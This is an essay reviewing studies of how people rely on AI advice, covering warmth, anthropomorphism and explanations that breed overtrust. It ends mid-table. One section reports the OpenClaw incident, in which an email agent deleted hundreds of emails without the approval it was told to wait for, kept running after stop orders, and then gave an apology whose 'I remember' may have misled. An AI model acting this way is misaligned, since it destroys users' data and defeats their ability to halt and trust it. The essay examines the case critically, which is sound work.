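Someone who is unsure whether an agent's work is correct can withhold approval until they know more. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examined a simpler version of that choice, whether to answer a question or say "I don't know". Its experiments asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Blank and random responses counted as declining, but a hesitant guess like "green?" counted as an answer.

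In each of the five experiments, some participants had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. Marcoccia and her co-authors chose questions that the model got wrong almost every time, so that following its advice would usually lead to a mistake. In the first experiment, participants could send questions to the model. The later experiments used three recorded answers for each question. One recorded answer claimed that the football team wore yellow shirts with black trim, but the correct answer is white and red. Participants chose whether to see the advice, except in the last experiment, where it appeared automatically.

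The last three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Half of the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined: no AI | Declined: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
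| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice available, participants almost stopped declining to answer. They also gave fewer correct answers, so the advice must have displaced some answers they would have got right on their own. Unpaid participants did about as well as if they had copied the advice every time. Copying would have produced at most about 11% correct answers on average, because only two of the 18 recorded AI answers contained a detail that the scoring accepted (a white uniform and a green turtle).

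Participants were less accurate with AI but more confident. In Experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Part of that gap could come from people who declined to answer and gave a low rating. But even if all of them had rated their confidence at zero, the remaining answers without AI would have averaged only about 36. Among paid participants, confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

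Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. In Experiment 2, people who could consult the AI did so on 4.9 of the six questions when paid and 5.4 when unpaid. In Experiment 3, they consulted it on 4.5 when paid and 5.3 when unpaid. Payment raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points among people with AI advice in all three experiments, but among those without it only in Experiment 2. Marcoccia and her co-authors had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but none of the experiments supported this. With or without AI, payment had only a small effect on declining, far too small to offset the effect of the advice.

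Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. At the rates in Experiment 3, a paid participant would lose an average of 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

This is strong evidence that an available AI answer can stop people from admitting that they do not know, but weaker evidence that they were unreasonable. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Leading models often answered most of the same questions correctly, so someone used to those models might sensibly expect good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether advice that is usually right would discourage people just as much from saying they do not know.

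The experiments also leave the role of language open, because they varied access to advice but not its wording. The recorded advice came in fluent sentences, and no group saw the same wrong answers as single words or with an admission of doubt. Participants might have accepted the bare word "yellow" just as readily, in which case the fluency made no difference. The researchers suggest that fluency may cut deliberation short, but also that people may trust the AI or find it easier to commit once any answer is available.

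### When people reject good advice

In other experiments, people rely on algorithms too little. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject advice or decisions from an algorithm that would be acceptable from a person. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even though it outperformed human judgment. The same paper cites a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues, which identified conditions under which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, a pattern known as algorithm appreciation.

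Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, help reconcile these findings. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 76,142 participants and finds that consumers are, on average, slightly averse to AI, with a standardised difference of −0.21. If one randomly chosen person rated an AI and another rated the alternative, the AI would get the lower rating about 56% of the time. But the result depends heavily on context and on how researchers run the study.

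*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines more than 160 studies and finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for a personal approach, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. They may prefer an AI's sales forecast, for example, but still want a doctor to diagnose skin cancer. So perceived capability matters, as the third premise requires, but it is not enough when people want individual treatment.

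People who say they would rather see a doctor may still accept a chatbot's diagnosis once they have read it, so these preferences do not tell us how people will respond to an answer already on the screen. Medical experiments that record actual decisions find that people rely on AI both too much and too little. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. The physicians could apparently have gained more from the model.

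*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found both patterns among the same 46 physicians. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one. When correct advice differed from their own answers, they adopted 77% of it if it came with a citation that supported it, but only 34% if it didn't. They resisted 92% of the wrong advice that came without such a citation, but only 35% of the wrong advice that came with one.

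A supporting citation made physicians more likely to accept both correct and wrong advice, but less selective between them. They adopted correct advice 26 percentage points more often than wrong advice without one, but only 12 points more often with one. Physicians judged which citations gave real support, so the questions with and without such support may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that what accompanies an answer can shift people from relying on it too little to relying on it too much.

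A person's own prior answer probably matters as well. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, even when moving further would make them more accurate. In the film experiments, many participants had little to base an estimate on and accepted nearly everything. Operators who delegate whole jobs to agents often have little to base an estimate on either.

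People usually become averse to relying on a system after seeing it make mistakes. But the volunteers in the smoke experiment followed a robot they had just watched fail, perhaps because they felt they had no time to think. Time pressure is not a sufficient explanation, though, because its effect on automation bias seems to vary with the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*.

The refund agent could produce both patterns in turn. While its mistakes go unnoticed, its record of apparent successes grows, and the engineer has less and less reason to check its work. If customers then report a very large overpayment, the engineer may go back to checking every line, even in routine changes that the agent almost never gets wrong.

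## Human-like manner and trust

The aid in Skitka's flight simulator had no name, voice or personality, but students still followed most of its wrong instructions. Language agents have a more human-like manner. They write "I", apologise and thank people for their patience. If that manner makes people trust an agent more than a plain machine with the same record, this supports the first premise, that fluent and confident language makes an agent seem more competent.

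Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. Discussions of it often conflate three things: human-like cues in the design, such as a name, a voice or emojis; the user's belief that the machine has a mind and can think, plan or feel; and the user's trust that the machine will do its job well.

Each of these can change without the others. A satnav can speak in a celebrity's voice without drivers thinking that it has a mind or knows the roads better. Most people believe dogs have minds but would not trust one to drive a car. People also trust pocket calculators without thinking they have minds. *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026), a meta-analysis of customer service, likewise treats humanlikeness, warmth and competence as separate perceptions. The first premise needs only a link between an agent's language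 and its perceived competence. That link could work by leading people to attribute a mind to the agent, but the premise could be true even if they don't.

### From ELIZA to a car called Iris

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private. Some psychiatrists thought it could grow into an automated form of therapy. The secretary's social response to ELIZA didn't require her to think it was good at anything, whereas the psychiatrists believed it could do a job.

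Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass collected many examples of people responding socially to computers and other media in *The Media Equation* (1996). In one experiment, people rated a computer more favourably when they entered their ratings on that computer than when they used another one, as if to avoid hurting its feelings. Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people do this out of habit, without believing that the computer has feelings. So human-like cues can change people's behaviour even when they don't think the machine has a mind.

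In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested whether human-like cues also increase trust. They put 100 people in a driving simulator, where some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The rest had the same self-driving car, but it was called Iris, and a recorded female voice delivered much the same script.

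After six minutes of driving, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Waytz and colleagues used these four ratings to measure how much participants attributed a mind to the car. Eight more questions measured trust, such as how willing participants were to give up control. On a second drive, another car hit theirs in a collision that was almost impossible to avoid and clearly the other driver's fault. The researchers recorded participants' heart rates, and 42 students watched videos and rated how startled each participant looked. The researchers counted staying calm as a behavioural sign of trust.

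The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Plain self-driving car compared with ordinary car | Iris compared with plain self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of a mind | 1.44 higher | 0.65 higher |
| Self-reported trust | 0.98 higher | About 0.3 higher, not significant |
| Calm after the crash | No significant difference | 0.68 higher |
| All trust measures combined | 0.93 higher | 0.48 higher |
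| Blame for the crash | 1.29 higher | 0.44 lower |

On the combined measure, a randomly chosen person with Iris would show more trust than a randomly chosen person with the plain self-driving car about 63% of the time. Both cars drove equally well, so the extra trust had no basis in performance. The clearest evidence of this extra trust is that people with Iris stayed calmer in a crash, but a pleasant voice might calm people without persuading them that the car drives well.

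The study is also weak evidence that people trusted Iris because they attributed a mind to it. The questions about mind covered being smart and planning a route well, which are forms of competence, so they partly measured the belief they were supposed to explain. The largest increase in attributed mind came from letting the car drive itself, without a name or voice. An agent that edits files and sends messages may likewise seem to have a mind because it acts on its own, regardless of how it writes.

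Pooled results are more mixed than the Iris experiment suggests. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 187 effects from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect on average, but many of the individual effects were negative. Most of the studies measured perceptions of robots. Roesler told Innovation Origins that the features improved perception but did not make robots seem safer, and perceived safety is closer to what an operator has to judge.

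Robots and virtual characters that look human can also make people uneasy, an effect called the uncanny valley. MacDorman and his co-authors pooled 247 measurements of this effect and found that it was large, about one standard deviation. That research concerns appearance, so it may not apply to an agent that only writes.

### Human-like chatbots in six countries

A larger and more recent study of human-like manner in chatbots, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. When a questionnaire asked directly, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious. But when participants described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More of them mentioned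 how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). Fluent conversation may therefore be one of the strongest human-like cues a chatbot has, while the 75% figure is probably high largely because the questionnaire asked about consciousness directly.

The second experiment assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of four versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in two ways:

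- **Design:** a local name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and varying response times, or a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery.
- **Sociability:** warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions, or a factual tone.

All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards each had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return. Sending more points therefore showed more trust.

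People rated the most human-like version of the chatbot 0.39 higher for human-likeness than the least human-like version, on a five-point scale, but not significantly higher for competence, intelligence or consciousness. The human-like cues also made the chatbot seem more engaging, as people wrote it more messages, but not more trustworthy. People sent the two versions almost exactly the same number of points, and the data ruled out a difference of even 0.2 standard deviations.

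This is the best evidence against the idea that a human-like manner is enough to make an AI seem competent. It is weaker evidence about fluency, because all four versions ran on the same model and wrote fluently. Someone who finds a plain, fluent chatbot competent may not find it more competent once it has a name and uses emojis. The points game also didn't measure the kind of trust an operator needs. Participants knew that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, so the game tested whether they expected it to be generous. The chat about food gave them little chance to see it succeed or fail at a task.

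The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like versions increased self-reported trust and made people keener to use the chatbot again. In Japan, the version with human-like design but a factual tone reduced both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. They compared each of three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, so about five of the 108 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect. With roughly 100 people per version in each country, the study could also have missed small and moderate effects. The results give reason to doubt that one design affects everyone alike, but they are a weak basis for predicting how Brazilians or Japanese will respond to an agent.

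### Warmth and the decision to check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested a more practical form of reliance. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, with links to sources. Three answers were wrong. For instance, when asked which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror, the chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins, which is right, or Asian elephants, which is wrong.

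Half of the participants saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, which opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and closed with a cheerful offer to explore further. Everyone could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answers. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sources, but the researchers measured trust after the task, when the chatbot's answers could already have affected it.

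Warmth did seem to affect which answer people chose, roughly doubling the odds that they agreed with a wrong one. Someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would agree with the warm one about two times in three. The estimate is imprecise, and anything from a slight increase in the odds to a nearly fourfold one would fit the data. The estimate also adjusts for how confident people were and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. People reported both after seeing the answer, so warmth could have changed those reports too, which makes the estimate harder to interpret.

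In Yazan and colleagues' study, the estimated effect of a chatbot's warmth on agreement was almost as large for correct answers as for wrong ones. They emphasise that the effect was significant only when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.030), but it narrowly missed significance when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree whatever the answer, which raises reliance without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy, perhaps because people who rejected a wrong answer often picked another wrong one from the remaining three.

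Few participants thought the tone had influenced them. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its tone, and four of those saw it as a reason to distrust the chatbot. Participants also found the neutral version fairly warm, rating its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm version. Like the cross-national study, this one therefore compared a pleasant, fluent chatbot with an even more pleasant one.

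An engineer who always tests refund changes would probably keep testing them if the agent became friendlier. A friendlier manner is riskier when a test result is ambiguous and the engineer has to decide whether to trust the result or the agent.

### An apology from an email agent

An agent's manner can also affect how people judge it after a failure. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, the agent that the computer science students had used. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot shows that she asked what was happening at 6:00 pm and had sent three increasingly urgent orders to stop by 6:03, while the agent went on running commands. She finally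 ran to the computer that hosted it and shut it down there.

Yue concluded that her instruction was lost when OpenClaw replaced older parts of the session with a summary, a process called compaction. OpenClaw does this when a session outgrows the language model's context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger it.

She then asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent acknowledged that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, told her she was right to be upset, and said it had saved a rule to show a plan and get approval first. It then apologized and promised that it would not happen again.

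This would be a good answer from an employee, because it names the rule, admits the breach without excuses and describes a remedy. But Yue had just restated the rule in her question, so a model without her original instruction could have written the same reply. If compaction had removed the instruction, "I remember" was misleading, because the agent did not have the rule when it deleted the emails. If some version of the rule had survived, the admission was accurate but more worrying, because the agent broke a rule it still had. Saving the rule somewhere safer would help only if compaction had removed it.

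The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. Either her messages did not reach the model while it was working, or they did and it continued. An operator can't tell from the apology which happened, but would need to know before reconnecting the agent.

Like the articulate reports described earlier, the promise to follow the rule is weak evidence, because a model trained to respond politely to complaints will probably make such a promise whether or not it will keep it. A conversation does not by itself change the underlying model, so the model does not learn from a complaint as an employee would from a reprimand.

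The saved rule is different because it could change what the agent does next. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the agent wrote it to a memory file whose contents survive compaction. Yue could open the file and see whether the rule was there, but that would not show that the agent would follow it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told another user she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

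A better test would give the agent copies of an inbox large enough to trigger compaction and count how often it deletes anything without approval. If the agent still broke the rule in one run in ten, it would have less than a 5% chance of completing 29 runs without a breach, so 29 clean runs would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below one in ten. Withholding permission to delete would protect the inbox without relying on the agent's memory.

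An agent's first-person confession can also draw attention away from the people who could fix the problem. The researcher Kate Crawford, who discussed Yue's case at Mobile World Congress, uses the phrase "accountability laundering" for companies that blame an algorithm for their failures (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). When an agent writes "I violated it", blaming the agent sounds natural, even though people decided where to store instructions and how to handle a stop command.

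Yue called her mistake a rookie error and wrote that she had become overconfident because the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She did not blame the agent's prose. Like the engineer with twelve clean checkout changes, she had relied on a real record from an easier task. She also had not meant to give the agent more autonomy, since she had told it to wait for approval. The incident is therefore poor evidence that fluent language leads people to delegate too much, but it clearly shows how little they can learn from an agent's articulate apology afterwards.

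Some people keep using an AI after a serious failure without believing that it will do better. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used diaries and interviews to study 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other parts of her life. A medical student who had received a made-up investment figure said that his trust could not be broken because he had never had any. Their continued use does not show that they were fooled, but the study recruited only daily users, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on chatbots after a similar failure.

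## Do explanations help people spot an AI's mistakes?

An agent can also win trust by giving reasons, which, unlike a friendly tone, can give readers something to check. Suppose the refund agent explains that it converts each refund into the currency's smallest unit by multiplying by 100. An engineer who remembers that yen has no equivalent of cents can see the fault without running a test. But if the agent says only that it now handles all currencies consistently, the engineer has nothing to check and may still feel reassured.

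In most experiments on this question, an "explanation" is the supporting detail given with an answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer. Explanation-induced overtrust occurs when this detail leads people to accept more of both the AI's wrong answers and its right ones. The table gives an invented example, where a good decision is accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

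| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 65% |
| Gap between the two | 20 points | 20 points |
| Good decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | 66% | 75% |
| Good decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| Good decisions if the AI is right 20% of the time | 54% | 45% |

The gap between the two acceptance rates measures how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. It is 20 points in both columns, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60, so the explanation hasn't helped readers tell which answers to reject. It has made them accept more answers overall, which improves their decisions if the AI is usually right and worsens them if it is usually wrong. Researchers choose how often the AI in an experiment is right, so a finding that explanations "improve accuracy" partly reflects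 that choice, and the two acceptance rates are more informative.

### Empty explanations

People sometimes respond to the mere presence of a reason. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they heard no reason and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing to the request. With 20 pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than none (24% agreed in both cases), while 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. People seem to have paid more attention to the reason when saying yes meant a longer wait.

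In a small 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, empty explanations for an app's nutrition advice earned about the same trust ratings as real ones. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied people's decisions instead of their ratings. They found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not improve the results of people and AI working together.

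Much of that early research used highlighted words or charts, whereas language models write paragraphs. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which made 2,730 judgments across five tasks. The explanations scored highly for quality but did not improve accuracy on any task. When estimating how far off a forecast was, the models were right 39% of the time with an explanation and 42% with the same data alone. A comparison with empty text suggested that longer text raised the models' stated confidence, whatever it contained. When the researchers fed in abnormal data, explanations also seemed to make the models less likely to flag an unreliable forecast. These results are weak evidence about human readers, but they are a reason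 for caution about having one model review another's explanations.

### Readers who cannot judge the reasons

The clearest evidence that explanations can make people overtrust an AI comes from skin diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, a harmless mole. Participants judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI that classified ten of the 12 correctly. All participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence level. Some also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how much each kind of help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

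| Kind of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a type of help improved people's accuracy when the AI was right, the more it reduced their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, written explanations increased agreement with right predictions by about 5 percentage points and with wrong ones by 6 or 7, so people agreed with the AI more often without getting better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. Written explanations did best overall because the AI was right 83% of the time. With effects of the same size, they would do worse than the bare prediction if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

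Overall accuracy also overstates the AI's benefit, because most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and missing a melanoma is far worse than seeing a doctor about a harmless mole. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points across all kinds of help. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so the overall gain of 6 points implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point.

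Xu and colleagues' method partly explains the result. One model classified the photograph, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for the classification, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4V rarely invented symptoms, but it exaggerated ambiguous ones. For example, it described a harmless but unusual mole as asymmetrical, a standard sign of melanoma. Someone who has seen few moles can't tell how much asymmetry is too much. Participants were also poor judges of the explanations' quality. When the AI was right, written explanations improved accuracy more than heatmaps did, and the advantage was clearest, at about 12 points, for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people without medical training found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

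In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people short profiles and asked them to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision, which should have helped them correct their extra reliance. Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive explanations to reduce accuracy, but found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the groups.

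Experience with the work does not always protect people from being misled by an AI's explanations. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written reasons. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports that recommendations without reasons improved the evaluators' decisions. Recommendations with reasons did not, although evaluators followed them more often. In particular, evaluators more often followed advice to reject proposals, including some that an expert panel wanted to keep.

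Earlier results from this research suggest that the reasons mainly affected subjective judgments. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it gave reasons, but not significantly more often on objective ones. An objective criterion gives screeners something to compare the reasons with. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

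### Readers who know the subject

Medical training seems to help more. Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to identify a skin disease from a photograph, allowing them to list three possibilities. Unlike the lay participants, the physicians benefited from the AI whether or not its prediction was right. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

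Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the persuasive effect as fading sharply with clinical training. That may be true, but the comparison between lay participants and physicians is weaker evidence for it than it looks, and Xu and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the two groups directly. The lay participants chose between two options and were right about 70% of the time without help, so a wrong AI prediction could change many right answers. The physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had few right answers to lose. They could also write down the AI's suggestion and still keep two ideas of their own.

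*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) provides better evidence that experts can use explanations. Dermatologists diagnosed melanoma significantly more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. In one of the study's two parts, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. The size of the gain did not depend on the dermatologists' experience, so basic expertise may be enough to benefit. Most engineers who supervise a coding agent have at least that, though not necessarily in every part of the software the agent changes.

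### Contradictions and sources

People can spot some AI mistakes without expertise. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

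| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The negative gaps arise because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what participants already believed. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Explanations also made participants more confident and less likely to have a follow-up question for Theta. They had one about two thirds of the time without an explanation or sources, but only 28% of the time with an explanation, regardless of whether Theta was right.

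Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one and 73% of those with none. The contradictions roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, and with only three of them, differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

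Sources were the only addition that increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so more careful participants may account for part of that difference.

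Supporting citations had the opposite effect on the physicians described earlier, making them less selective. Those citations backed up the AI's advice even when it was wrong, whereas Kim and colleagues' sources were mostly accurate and so tended to conflict with Theta's mistakes. A link helps readers find errors only if it leads to evidence that could contradict the answer.

Asking for more explanation may not help much. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT. The participants then tried again, this time asking ChatGPT for a step-by-step explanation, for example, or challenging its answer. They changed their own answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. One participant checked sources and found that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size when calculating how many grains of rice would be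 on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. An operator who asks an agent whether it is sure may likewise become more confident without learning anything.

### Puzzles and arguments

The same kind of explanation can help with one task and not with another. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared picture puzzles with verbal arguments from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In the puzzles, people work out the rules behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape.

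In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. They could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer, then slipped to 49% after the explanation or heatmap. Average confidence on a five-point scale fell from 3.66 to 3.61, then rose to 3.81. The explanations seem to have persuaded students without helping them learn, but these results combine written explanations with heatmaps. The experiment also had no group that looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, and a third look might raise confidence by itself.

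In the next two experiments, separate groups of 20 students got different kinds of help with ten puzzles or ten LSAT questions. The AI was right about six of the ten in both experiments. Students "corrected" a wrong answer if they chose the right one instead.

| What came with the AI's answer | Puzzles: wrong answers corrected | Puzzles: accuracy | Arguments: wrong answers corrected | Arguments: accuracy |
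|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 53.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 16.2% | 57.0% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by LSAT experts | – | – | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 37.5% | 60.5% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students with written explanations corrected few wrong answers on the puzzles, and Cohen and colleagues at first took this as evidence that fluent explanations hide mistakes. In a revised version of the paper, with a more cautious title, they acknowledge that the difference in corrections was not statistically significant. No addition to the AI's answer significantly improved accuracy on the puzzles.

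On LSAT questions, students who saw a language model's explanation accepted more right answers than any other group and also corrected more wrong ones. They did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, whereas students who saw only its answer did worse. This is strong evidence against the view that fluent explanations only persuade. Explanations may have helped here because an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words, so a reader can compare them line by line, while checking an explanation of a puzzle requires turning sentences back into shapes.

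Cohen and colleagues point out that the experiments also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were. On LSAT questions, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, which would make probabilities less useful there. So the experiments show that the effect of explanations varies, but not that the difference between pictures and words is the cause.

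Students were also less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they were confident in their own. In the first experiment, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest.

### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Many current models write out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Companies often show users a summary of the trace instead. A model can also write a post-hoc explanation, which argues for an answer after the fact. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations with a two-sided explanation, which gives reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

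The participants were 125 high-school graduates, split into five groups of 25. Each saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. Most participants could follow the reasoning, but the problems were too hard for them to solve themselves.

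| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
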